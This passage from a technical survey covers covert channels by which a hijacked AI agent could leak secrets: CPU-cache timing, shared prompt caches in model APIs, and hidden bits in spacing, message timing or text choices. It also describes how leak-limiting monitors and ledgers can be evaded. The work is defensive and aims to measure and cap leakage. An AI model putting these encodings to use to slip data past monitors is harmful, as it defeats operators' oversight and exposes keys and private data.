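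Ge and colleagues conclude that time protection is effective for "closing all studied timing channels", but two of these rows are less reassuring. The second-level cache on the Intel chip still leaked 0.05 bits per signal. If two groups alternated in 10-millisecond slots, that would be 2.5 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under two minutes. They attribute this leak to the prefetcher, which loads data the processor expects a program to need. Disabling it reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits per signal. In the last row, the noise was so large that the test couldn't rule out a leak of 0.2 bits per signal.

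The overhead was low. A protected switch took about 30 microseconds on the Intel chip, compared with 271 for clearing every cache. Even with the wait extended to 58.8 microseconds, switching used only about 0.6% of a 10-millisecond slot. With the full defence, four test programs that each shared a core with an attacker ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. The attacker was always busy, so these figures don't include time lost to idle slots.

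When the sender is malicious, Ge and colleagues allow only one group to run at a time on the whole machine, because they have no defence for the memory bus. Sixteen single-core agents in separate groups would have to take turns on a 16-core server, leaving 15 cores idle. Ge and colleagues do let several cloud customers run at once, but then they aim only to stop side channels, reasoning that a malicious virtual machine with outside access can leak its data anyway. An operator who has put an agent behind a gateway to prevent such leaks needs to run one group at a time.

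In later work, time protection still depends on hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a formal model of time protection, but notes that even a prototype with the most restrictive policy remained somewhat vulnerable because contemporary processors lacked the necessary mechanisms.

### Taking away the clock

Hu (1992) describes fuzzy time, a technique used in Digital's VAX security kernel to make every clock available to a program inaccurate. The kernel delays events that could serve as a clock, such as the completion of a disk request, and delivers them at random ticks about 20 milliseconds apart.

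According to Gray, Hu claimed that fuzzy time reduced the bus channel from over 1,000 bits a second to under ten, using 5% to 6% of processor time. But the developers measured the lower figure with an attack they had built themselves. Gray points out that a better attack might be faster, so the test gives only a minimum for the channel's capacity. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with the same average tick and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about five seconds.

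Gray also notes that fuzzy time adds a delay to every disk request and reply, and that Hu's published tests focused on throughput, not response time. A few tens of milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that already waits seconds for a language model, but a program that needs accurate time might be unusable under fuzzy time.

A program can also make its own clock with two threads, which are parts that run at the same time. One counts in a loop while the other checks the count. *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* (Aviram, Hu and colleagues, 2010) therefore presents Determinator, an operating system that prevents threads from observing each other's progress. Each process has its own memory and exchanges data with others only at fixed points in the program. A process can limit how long another runs by setting a number of instructions, not seconds.

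A job's output then depends only on its inputs, however the provider shares the hardware. The only timing information that gets out is how long the whole job took, and the provider can limit this leak by returning results at fixed intervals, like the release windows described earlier. Customers can share processors without dividing caches or leaving slots idle, because their programs have no clock to measure the interference.

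Aviram, Weng and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism*, report that programs with large, separate pieces of work ran about as fast on Determinator as on conventional systems, while programs whose parts communicate frequently ran much slower. Determinator was a research prototype without permanent storage, and it couldn't run existing operating systems.

This design suits an agent poorly because an agent repeatedly waits for answers from models and websites. Each answer would have to end one job and start another, so a task with 20 tool calls would expose about 20 job times instead of one. The gateway would have to pace all of them and give each answer a timestamp that reveals no more than the schedule already does.

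### "Deterministic scheduling" in agent designs

Recent proposals for agents apply the term to designs that do much less than these systems. In AgenticOS, Zhao and colleagues give the Ghost Kernel deterministic time slices, but its three listed functions don't include clearing or dividing caches. Fixed slices alone would have left all the unprotected cache leaks in the table above in place.

Tallam and Miller use the term for the fixed sequence of tool calls described earlier, which doesn't affect another task on the same processor. They also suggest denying untrusted code access to accurate timers or making the timers less precise. The code can get around this by using a counting thread as a clock, unless the system also restricts threads, as Determinator does.

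An operator considering a product with "deterministic scheduling" should find out what happens to unused time, how the system treats caches, whether it pads the time taken to clear them, and whether other customers' tasks run on other cores at the same time.

### Prompt caches in shared model services

Even if an agent has its own computer, its requests usually go to a model that serves many customers. The model calculates intermediate results for each token in a prompt. Providers often cache these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which tends to make the reply start sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

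Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, so these numbers are out of date.

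Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct an unknown prompt word by word, because a single wrong token ends the match and testing a guess adds it to the cache. They consider known templates with blanks for personal information easier targets, since an attacker would have fewer possibilities to test.

More recent tests found that a shared account can undo the providers' fixes. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, with one model from each. Fahey detected no sharing between customers who contacted the providers directly. But when customers went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers under its own account, the tests detected sharing at all three:

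| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter customers |
|---|---|
| Groq | Cached text in all replies that reported a count |
| Fireworks | Faster replies, 0.386 seconds on average instead of 0.428 |
| OpenAI | Cached text in 4.8% of replies |

Each provider saw OpenRouter as a single customer. When people used OpenRouter with their own provider accounts, Fahey again detected no sharing. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but didn't reply after Fahey granted it.

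The direct tests are weaker evidence for separate caches than the OpenRouter tests are for shared ones. Fahey counted a timing difference only if the chance of a false alarm was less than one in 100 million. That standard is sensible for accusing a provider, but it can miss a weak leak. At Groq, for example, the direct test between two accounts gave a probability of 0.8%, which Fahey counted as no detection. Groq's replies in that test also reported no cached text, which supports Fahey's conclusion.

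A company that sends all its agents' requests through one gateway and one model account can create the same problem internally. The mailbox assistant could signal to the public web agent by choosing which texts to put in the cache. Separate accounts prevent this only if the provider keeps a separate cache for each account. The company should assign accounts by label, so that agents share a cache only if they may read each other's data.

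### What separate caches cost

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They argue that this keeps most of the benefit of caching because different users' prompts rarely share a long opening, but they didn't measure this. The argument is weaker for agents, because a company's agents may all begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions, which can run to thousands of tokens.

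Fahey reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input to its GPT-5 models. The table applies that discount to a shared opening of 10,000 tokens and gives the cost per user in full-price tokens. It assumes that cached text stays available and that another user has already loaded the opening into the shared cache.

| Calls per user | Shared cache | Separate caches | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|
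| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 59,000 | 500,000 |

Separate caches cost ten times as much as a shared one for a single question but only 18% more for an agent that makes 50 calls, so isolation is more practical for long agent tasks than for short ones. The provider could reduce the cost further by keeping the common opening permanently in a shared cache and separating only the text that follows. Every request would then start quickly, so the speed would reveal nothing about other users. The opening must contain no secrets, and no user's activity should be able to remove it from the cache.

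Gu and colleagues also suggest delaying replies that use the cache so that they take as long as the others. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save computing time. A delay isn't enough if the reply reports the number of cached tokens, as it did in some of Fahey's tests. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference for DeepSeek, but they could still detect its cache from the token count. The provider would also have to remove the discount for cached tokens, because otherwise the bill would show that the cache was used, a kind of leak Lampson warned about in 1973.

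### Why a model's response time can't simply be constant

Response time depends on content even without a prompt cache. Longer replies and longer chains of reasoning take longer to generate. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives faster. Gu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that used the resulting delays between packets to learn about replies.

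Tallam and Miller propose padding sensitive operations to their worst-case running time, as cryptographic software does. Unlike an encryption routine, a model has no short, predictable worst case. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and usually writes 400, which takes eight seconds. If its limit is 8,000 tokens, every reply would have to be padded to 160 seconds. An agent that makes 20 calls would need 53 minutes instead of less than three. Heavy demand from other customers could still push some replies past 160 seconds, and an observer would see the delay.

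Time classes are a compromise that adds less delay. If the gateway releases each reply after 10, 40 or 160 seconds, the delay can carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. Limiting the length of the reply helps more. A yes/no answer needs only one or two tokens if the model doesn't reason first, so a fixed wait of two seconds might cover almost every case.

Such a wait hides the model's running time only from whoever receives the reply. If the model finishes early and the provider gives the free capacity to another customer, that customer may notice its work speed up. To prevent this, the provider has to reserve the capacity for the full period, which leaves as much hardware idle as fixed slots do.

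### When to use a dedicated machine

Cloud providers make money by letting many customers share hardware, and Aviram and colleagues argue that dividing that hardware into fixed portions undermines the business. They suggest that customers who need detailed timing information run some of their work on machines they own or lease exclusively. This also protects secrets, because no other customer can observe the caches, bus or processor time.

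A dedicated machine is the better choice when a hijacked agent could reach a long-lived secret, such as a cryptographic key, and other tasks on the shared machine can communicate with outsiders. Current processors offer no complete defence in that situation, and running one group at a time on a shared machine may waste more hardware than leasing a small dedicated one. The cost per task depends on how busy the agent keeps the machine. Compared with a machine in constant use, it is about 1.4 times as high at 70% use and 20 times as high at 5%.

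A customer's own agents can still share a cache on a leased machine, as the mailbox assistant and the public web agent would if the company ran both on it. Outsiders can still observe response times, so the gateway must keep pacing replies. If the agent uses a model on someone else's servers, that provider's rules still determine whether the prompt cache is shared.

A company with many agents can often avoid most of the expense by grouping them by label. Ten agents that may all read the same files can share one machine without special scheduling, because each may already read anything the others could leak. Agents that handle public data can share another. The company pays for some unused capacity on each machine, but it no longer relies on a processor to isolate the timing of agents with different labels.

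## Measuring the remaining leak and setting a limit

After standardising, padding and pacing an agent's output, an operator still needs to know how many bits can leak. Running known attacks gives a lower bound on this residual capacity, because a better attack may leak more. Counting every choice the gateway still permits gives an upper bound, provided the count is complete.

### Bits sent and bits recovered

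Mutual information measures how much a received signal reveals about the one sent. Let X be a bit that the agent hides and Y the bit that the accomplice reads. Then

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of sent and read bits. p(x,y) is the share of cases with a given combination, and p(x) × p(y) is the share expected if X and Y were independent. The mutual information is zero if these shares are equal for every combination, and one bit if the accomplice reads every bit correctly and zeros and ones are equally common.

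Suppose a test hides 200 bits, with these results:

| | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sent 1 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The top left cell has a share of 0.45, where chance would give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it contributes 0.45 × log₂ 1.5 = 0.263. The other cells contribute −0.100, −0.150 and 0.283. The total is 0.296 bits of information per hidden bit, so with ideal error correction, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 865 hidden bits.

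Metere uses this measure to score the Enclawed tests described earlier, in which an encoder hides random bits and a decoder tries to recover them. If the monitor blocks a message, the decoder gets an empty string. Metere pools the pairs of sent and read bits across all trials and message positions, then calculates the mutual information.

In a small sample, even unrelated bits look slightly related, because the counts rarely match the expected shares exactly. The Miller–Madow correction allows for this by subtracting

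(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where r and c are the numbers of different values sent and read, and N is the number of bits. For the table above it is 0.0036, which lowers the estimate to 0.292. Metere sets any negative result to zero. If the decoder always reads the same value, c is 1, and both the estimate and the correction are exactly zero.

The receiver's accuracy, 80% in the table, is a simpler measure but can mislead. A receiver who is wrong about every bit has 0% accuracy yet learns the whole secret, because an accomplice can reverse each bit. If 90% of the secret's bits are zeros, a receiver who always answers "0" is right 90% of the time but learns nothing.

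Metere's own objection is that the formula 1 − H(a), which converts an accuracy a into bits, can't give a negative result, so random variation around 50% always makes a closed channel appear slightly open. Metere puts this error at around a tenth of a percent, which would fit a sample of several hundred bits.

### What a measured zero means

Metere's reported zeros under full enforcement apply only to the encoders tested. Capacity depends on the best possible encoder and decoder, so an untried pair may still leak data, just as gaps matched to the time grid would get past Enclawed's rounding. Metere recommends adding encoders suited to the agent's field, since finance and healthcare messages offer different places to hide data.

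The sample size limits the claim even for the encoders tested. Metere reports 20 trials per channel but not the length of each secret. Suppose each trial hid 32 bits, for a total of 640, and the receiver got exactly half of them right. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / 640) = 50% ± 3.87 percentage points

If errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, an accuracy of 53.87% means that each hidden bit carries 1 − H(0.5387), or about 0.0043, bits of information. A test of N bits that scores exactly 50% can't rule out a leak of about 2.8/N bits per hidden bit. The last column below applies this to an agent that sends 100 messages a day, each with 100 places to hide a bit.

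| Bits tested | Highest accuracy the test can't rule out | Possible leak per hidden bit | Possible leak per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8% | 0.028 bits | 279 bits |
| 640 | 53.9% | 0.0043 bits | 43 bits |
| 10,000 | 51.0% | 0.00028 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 0.0000028 bits | 0.03 bits |

With 640 bits, the test result is consistent with a leak that would release a 256-bit key in six days. The correction and the floor at zero can also hide a small leak. If the true accuracy is 52%, a 640-bit test will give an estimate of exactly zero almost half the time.

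Sample size matters most for defences that involve randomness, such as random delays or a rephrasing model. For a fixed rule, reading the code gives better evidence than running more trials.

Pooling single bits can miss a much larger leak. Suppose the agent hides 32 bits in each message by using one space for 0 and two for 1, and a filter swaps all the single and double spaces in a random half of the messages. Over many messages, the receiver is right half the time at every position, so the pooled estimate approaches zero. But if the first bit is always 0, the receiver can use it to tell whether the spaces were swapped and recover the other 31 bits. Enclawed's fixed rules don't behave like this, but a rephraser that changes its style from one message to the next might. Testing whole secrets instead of single bits would require a table with 2³² rows and 2³² columns, which is far too large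 to fill.

Test conditions can also understate a leak. Gligor says to measure with only the sender and receiver running, because other programs can cut a channel's speed by up to about 75%, and an attacker may use the channel when no other programs are running. Independent evaluators must be able to repeat the measurement.

### Counting what the gateway permits

Counting the possible outputs doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Suppose the mailbox assistant can send its manager up to ten status messages a day, with at most one in each of 96 fifteen-minute windows. For each message, it chooses one of the template's 90 permitted texts and one of four padded sizes. It also fetches one page every hour from a list of 16.

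| What the assistant can choose | Options | Most it can carry in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Text of each message | 90 | 10 × 6.5 = 65 bits |
| Size of each message | 4 | 10 × 2 = 20 bits |
| Which ten of the 96 windows to use | About 11 trillion | 43 bits |
| Page to fetch each hour | 16 | 24 × 4 = 96 bits |
| **Total** | | **224 bits** |

The option to send fewer than ten messages adds almost nothing. At this rate, a 256-bit key takes at least 27 hours to leak. Without the cap of ten messages, the assistant would have 361 options in every window, and the messages alone could carry 816 bits a day instead of 128.

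The count also shows which changes would help most. Fetching the pages in a preset order would remove 96 bits, and making the messages the same size and sending them at ten fixed times would remove another 63, leaving 65. Allowing one free-text comment of 100 lower-case letters or spaces each day could add as many as 475 bits, more than the table's total.

Free text is hard to count because so many wordings are acceptable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes one way to reduce the options. It considers an attacker who controls a server that runs a language model and hides the model's own weights in its replies. A verifier repeats the model's calculation with the same input and the same random seed, which leaves only one permitted choice for most tokens. If a share p of the tokens still has up to q permitted choices, a reply of ℓ tokens can carry at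 most

ℓ × (p + δ) × log₂ q bits

where δ is a margin for replies with more such tokens than average. The paper uses p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on its experiments. With a margin of 0.01, a 400-token reply could carry at most 12 bits. This bound covers tampering with the choice of tokens, but not an injected email, because the email is part of the input that the verifier uses too.

An upper bound is unreliable if the operator overlooks a path. For example, if the assistant can also look up any domain name, the true total may be thousands of times higher than 224 bits. The measured result and the count are therefore most useful together, because a test can reveal a path that the count left out, while the count covers encodings that nobody thought to test.

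### A ledger that limits the total

A gateway can also keep a running total and stop the agent when it reaches a limit. Metere's monitor has a ledger for each destination, which works like a bucket of permitted bits:

1. The bucket refills at a set rate.
2. When the agent sends a message, a scanner estimates how many hidden bits it could carry. For a block of Base64, a common way to write binary data as text, the estimate is six bits per character.
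3. The monitor subtracts the estimate from the bucket.
4. If the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

Suppose a full bucket holds 600 bits and refills at 100 bits an hour. A message with 80 characters of Base64 uses 480 bits, leaving 120. A second message of the same size needs 360 more bits, so it has to wait 3.6 hours. Over a day, the agent can use at most 600 + 24 × 100 = 3,000 bits.

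The size of the bucket matters as much as the refill rate. A 256-bit key fits into 43 Base64 characters, which use 258 bits, so a full bucket would let the whole key out at once. Gligor similarly notes that a rate normally describes only channels that can run indefinitely, but that a channel that disappears after carrying a fixed amount of data is still a threat if that amount is large.

Metere argues that the ledger also limits leaks through encodings the monitor doesn't recognise, and describes the scanner's estimates as deliberate over-counts. This is plausible for Base64, but doubtful when an agent encodes information by choosing between two harmless sentences, because neither sentence contains anything the scanner would count.

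*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for agents that extend and improve themselves, proposes a ledger that doesn't need to recognise hidden data. It keeps two totals for each kind of secret, K. Whenever the agent reads data of that kind, the ledger adds its length to ingress[K]. Whenever the agent sends anything, the ledger adds the full length of the message to egress[K] for every kind the agent holds, because any part of the message might encode any of those secrets. Then

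leak(K) ≤ min(ingress[K], egress[K])

An agent that has read only a yes/no answer about a merger can leak at most one bit about it, however many emails it writes. This ledger counts twenty such answers as up to 20 bits, a running total that FIDES's typed labels don't track.

The totals have to cover the agent's whole history. Suppose it reads 100 bits during one request and sends nothing, then sends 100 bits during the next request and reads nothing. The minimum of bits read and bits sent is zero for each request but 100 for the running totals, and all 100 bits may have leaked.

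The ledger can measure length as the size of the data after any lossless compression, since on average this can't be smaller than the information in the data. Better compression gives a tighter bound. *L3M* warns that the bound holds only if nothing bypasses the ledger. For example, if the agent signals through the timing of its messages and the ledger counts only bytes, the egress total will be too low. The ingress total remains a valid limit as long as the ledger records everything the agent reads.

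### How separate limits multiply

A limit of 100 bits a day for each destination allows an agent with four destinations to leak 400 bits a day. Eight such agents with access to the same secret can leak 3,200 bits a day if each sends a different part. If the allowance also resets with every session, and each agent runs ten sessions a day, the total rises to 32,000 bits.

Gligor recommends adding the rates of channels that operate in parallel, although the US criteria don't require it. For agents, the total should cover every agent that can read a secret and every destination where an accomplice might be watching.

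An attacker may also invent new destinations to get more buckets. Metere limits the size of the ledger so that invented destinations can't fill memory. An operator should check what happens when the ledger reaches that limit, because a destination that loses its entry might return with a full bucket. A fixed list of permitted recipients avoids the problem.

Sharing one bucket would keep the total limit from growing with the number of agents, but it can create a new covert channel. Gligor describes how a sender can signal by using up a shared resource or leaving some of it, which the receiver detects by trying to use the resource. If the mailbox assistant empties the shared bucket, a public web agent will notice that its message is late. Giving each agent a fixed share prevents this. With eight agents and a combined limit of 100 bits a day, each gets 12.5 bits, and no agent can use another's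 unused share.

### Is one bit per second low?

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense adopted as a standard in 1985, give guidance on covert-channel rates. The last column of the table shows this guidance applied to a 256-bit key.

| Rate | Guidance | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits a second | "High", because many computer terminals ran at about this speed | Under 2.6 seconds |
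| Under 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most applications | Over 4.3 minutes |
| Over 0.1 bits a second | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible | Under 43 minutes |

Gligor's 1993 guide gives a stricter reading of the criteria. It recommends eliminating channels above 0.1 bits a second wherever possible, reducing those that can't be eliminated to 1 bit a second or less, and ignoring channels below 0.1. But it says that no specific policy justifies these numbers, and that the right limits depend on where the system is used.

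At one bit a second, a channel can leak 86,400 bits a day, enough for 337 keys of 256 bits, so that rate is not low when the secret is a short key. The mailbox assistant can leak 224 bits a day, or about 0.0026 bits a second. A designer following the guide would ignore a channel that slow, although it can leak a 256-bit key in little more than a day.

Gligor gives a similar example with a 64-bit key that is valid for eight hours. At 0.1 bits a second, the whole key leaks in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests 0.002 bits a second instead, so that leaking the key takes longer than its lifetime.

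Gligor's example at the other extreme is a collection of 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits. Gligor considers a leak of 10,000 bits a second acceptable for this collection, because it would release only 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the total. The two limits differ by a factor of five million. But the second assumes that the images are about equally valuable. If one shows something important, an attacker who can choose which image to leak can leak it in three and a half minutes.

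Current US guidance leaves the limit on leakage to the operator. *SC-31*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to look for covert channels and estimate the maximum rate at which they could leak data, but doesn't set an acceptable rate.

Keeping records has limits too. Gligor notes that the criteria require only the ability to record covert-channel use, not that anyone turn recording on. Records also can't normally show what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it. After an attack, though, an operator can use records of how many messages an agent sent, and what choices it had, to calculate the most it could have leaked.

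### Setting a limit for each secret

A limit should start from the secret, not from what the defences happen to achieve:

1. **List the secrets the agent can read.** Remove any it doesn't need. In AgenticOS, for example, Zhao and colleagues have the gateway hold passwords and keys, so the agent never receives them and can't leak them.
2. **Decide how many bits of each secret its owner can afford to lose.** This depends on the secret's value as well as its size. If an attacker learns 128 bits of a random 256-bit key, 2¹²⁸ possibilities remain, too many to try. For a merger, even one bit may be too much. Some public-key systems also need more caution, because part of a private key can be enough to calculate the rest.
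3. **Divide by the secret's lifetime.** The result is the limit for all agents, destinations and sessions together.
4. **Share the limit among the agents that can read the secret,** and compare each share with a count of everything that agent can choose.
5. **If the count is too high,** remove some of the agent's choices, replace the secret more often, or take away access to it.
6. **Test the finished system with working encoders,** and repeat the test whenever a tool, template or destination changes.

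The table shows how the limit varies. The customer database has 10,000 records of 200 bits each, and its owner accepts the loss of one record a year.

| Secret | Acceptable loss | Lifetime | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key, replaced monthly | 128 bits | 30 days | 4.3 bits a day |
| 256-bit key, replaced daily | 128 bits | 1 day | 128 bits a day |
| 256-bit key, replaced hourly | 128 bits | 1 hour | 5.3 bits an hour (128 a day) if the old key stays useful; 128 bits an hour if it doesn't |
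| Customer database | 200 bits | 1 year | 0.55 bits a day |
| Whether a merger is going ahead | 0 bits | Until the announcement | 0 bits |

Replacing the key every hour helps only if the old key stops working. If a service accepts old keys for another day, each key works for about a day, even if its owner replaces it every hour. An attacker who has recorded data encrypted with the old key can also still use that key to decrypt it. An agent that keeps the old key in its memory can go on leaking it, so the operator should delete it there as well.

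The mailbox assistant can leak 224 bits a day, which meets only the looser hourly limit. The version with fixed times, one message size and a preset order of pages can leak 65 bits a day, which also meets the limit for daily replacement. Both versions far exceed the limit for a monthly key.

A diagnosis, a salary or a merger plan can't be replaced. The database owner's limit of 0.55 bits a day is less than the one bit that a daily yes/no choice can reveal, so an agent that can read the whole database can't meet it and still decide anything that outsiders see. The owner could instead give the agent one record at a time and erase its memory between records, which limits each session's leak to 200 bits about one customer. For the merger, the operator has to keep the answer from the agent or make everything outsiders can observe the same whatever the answer is.
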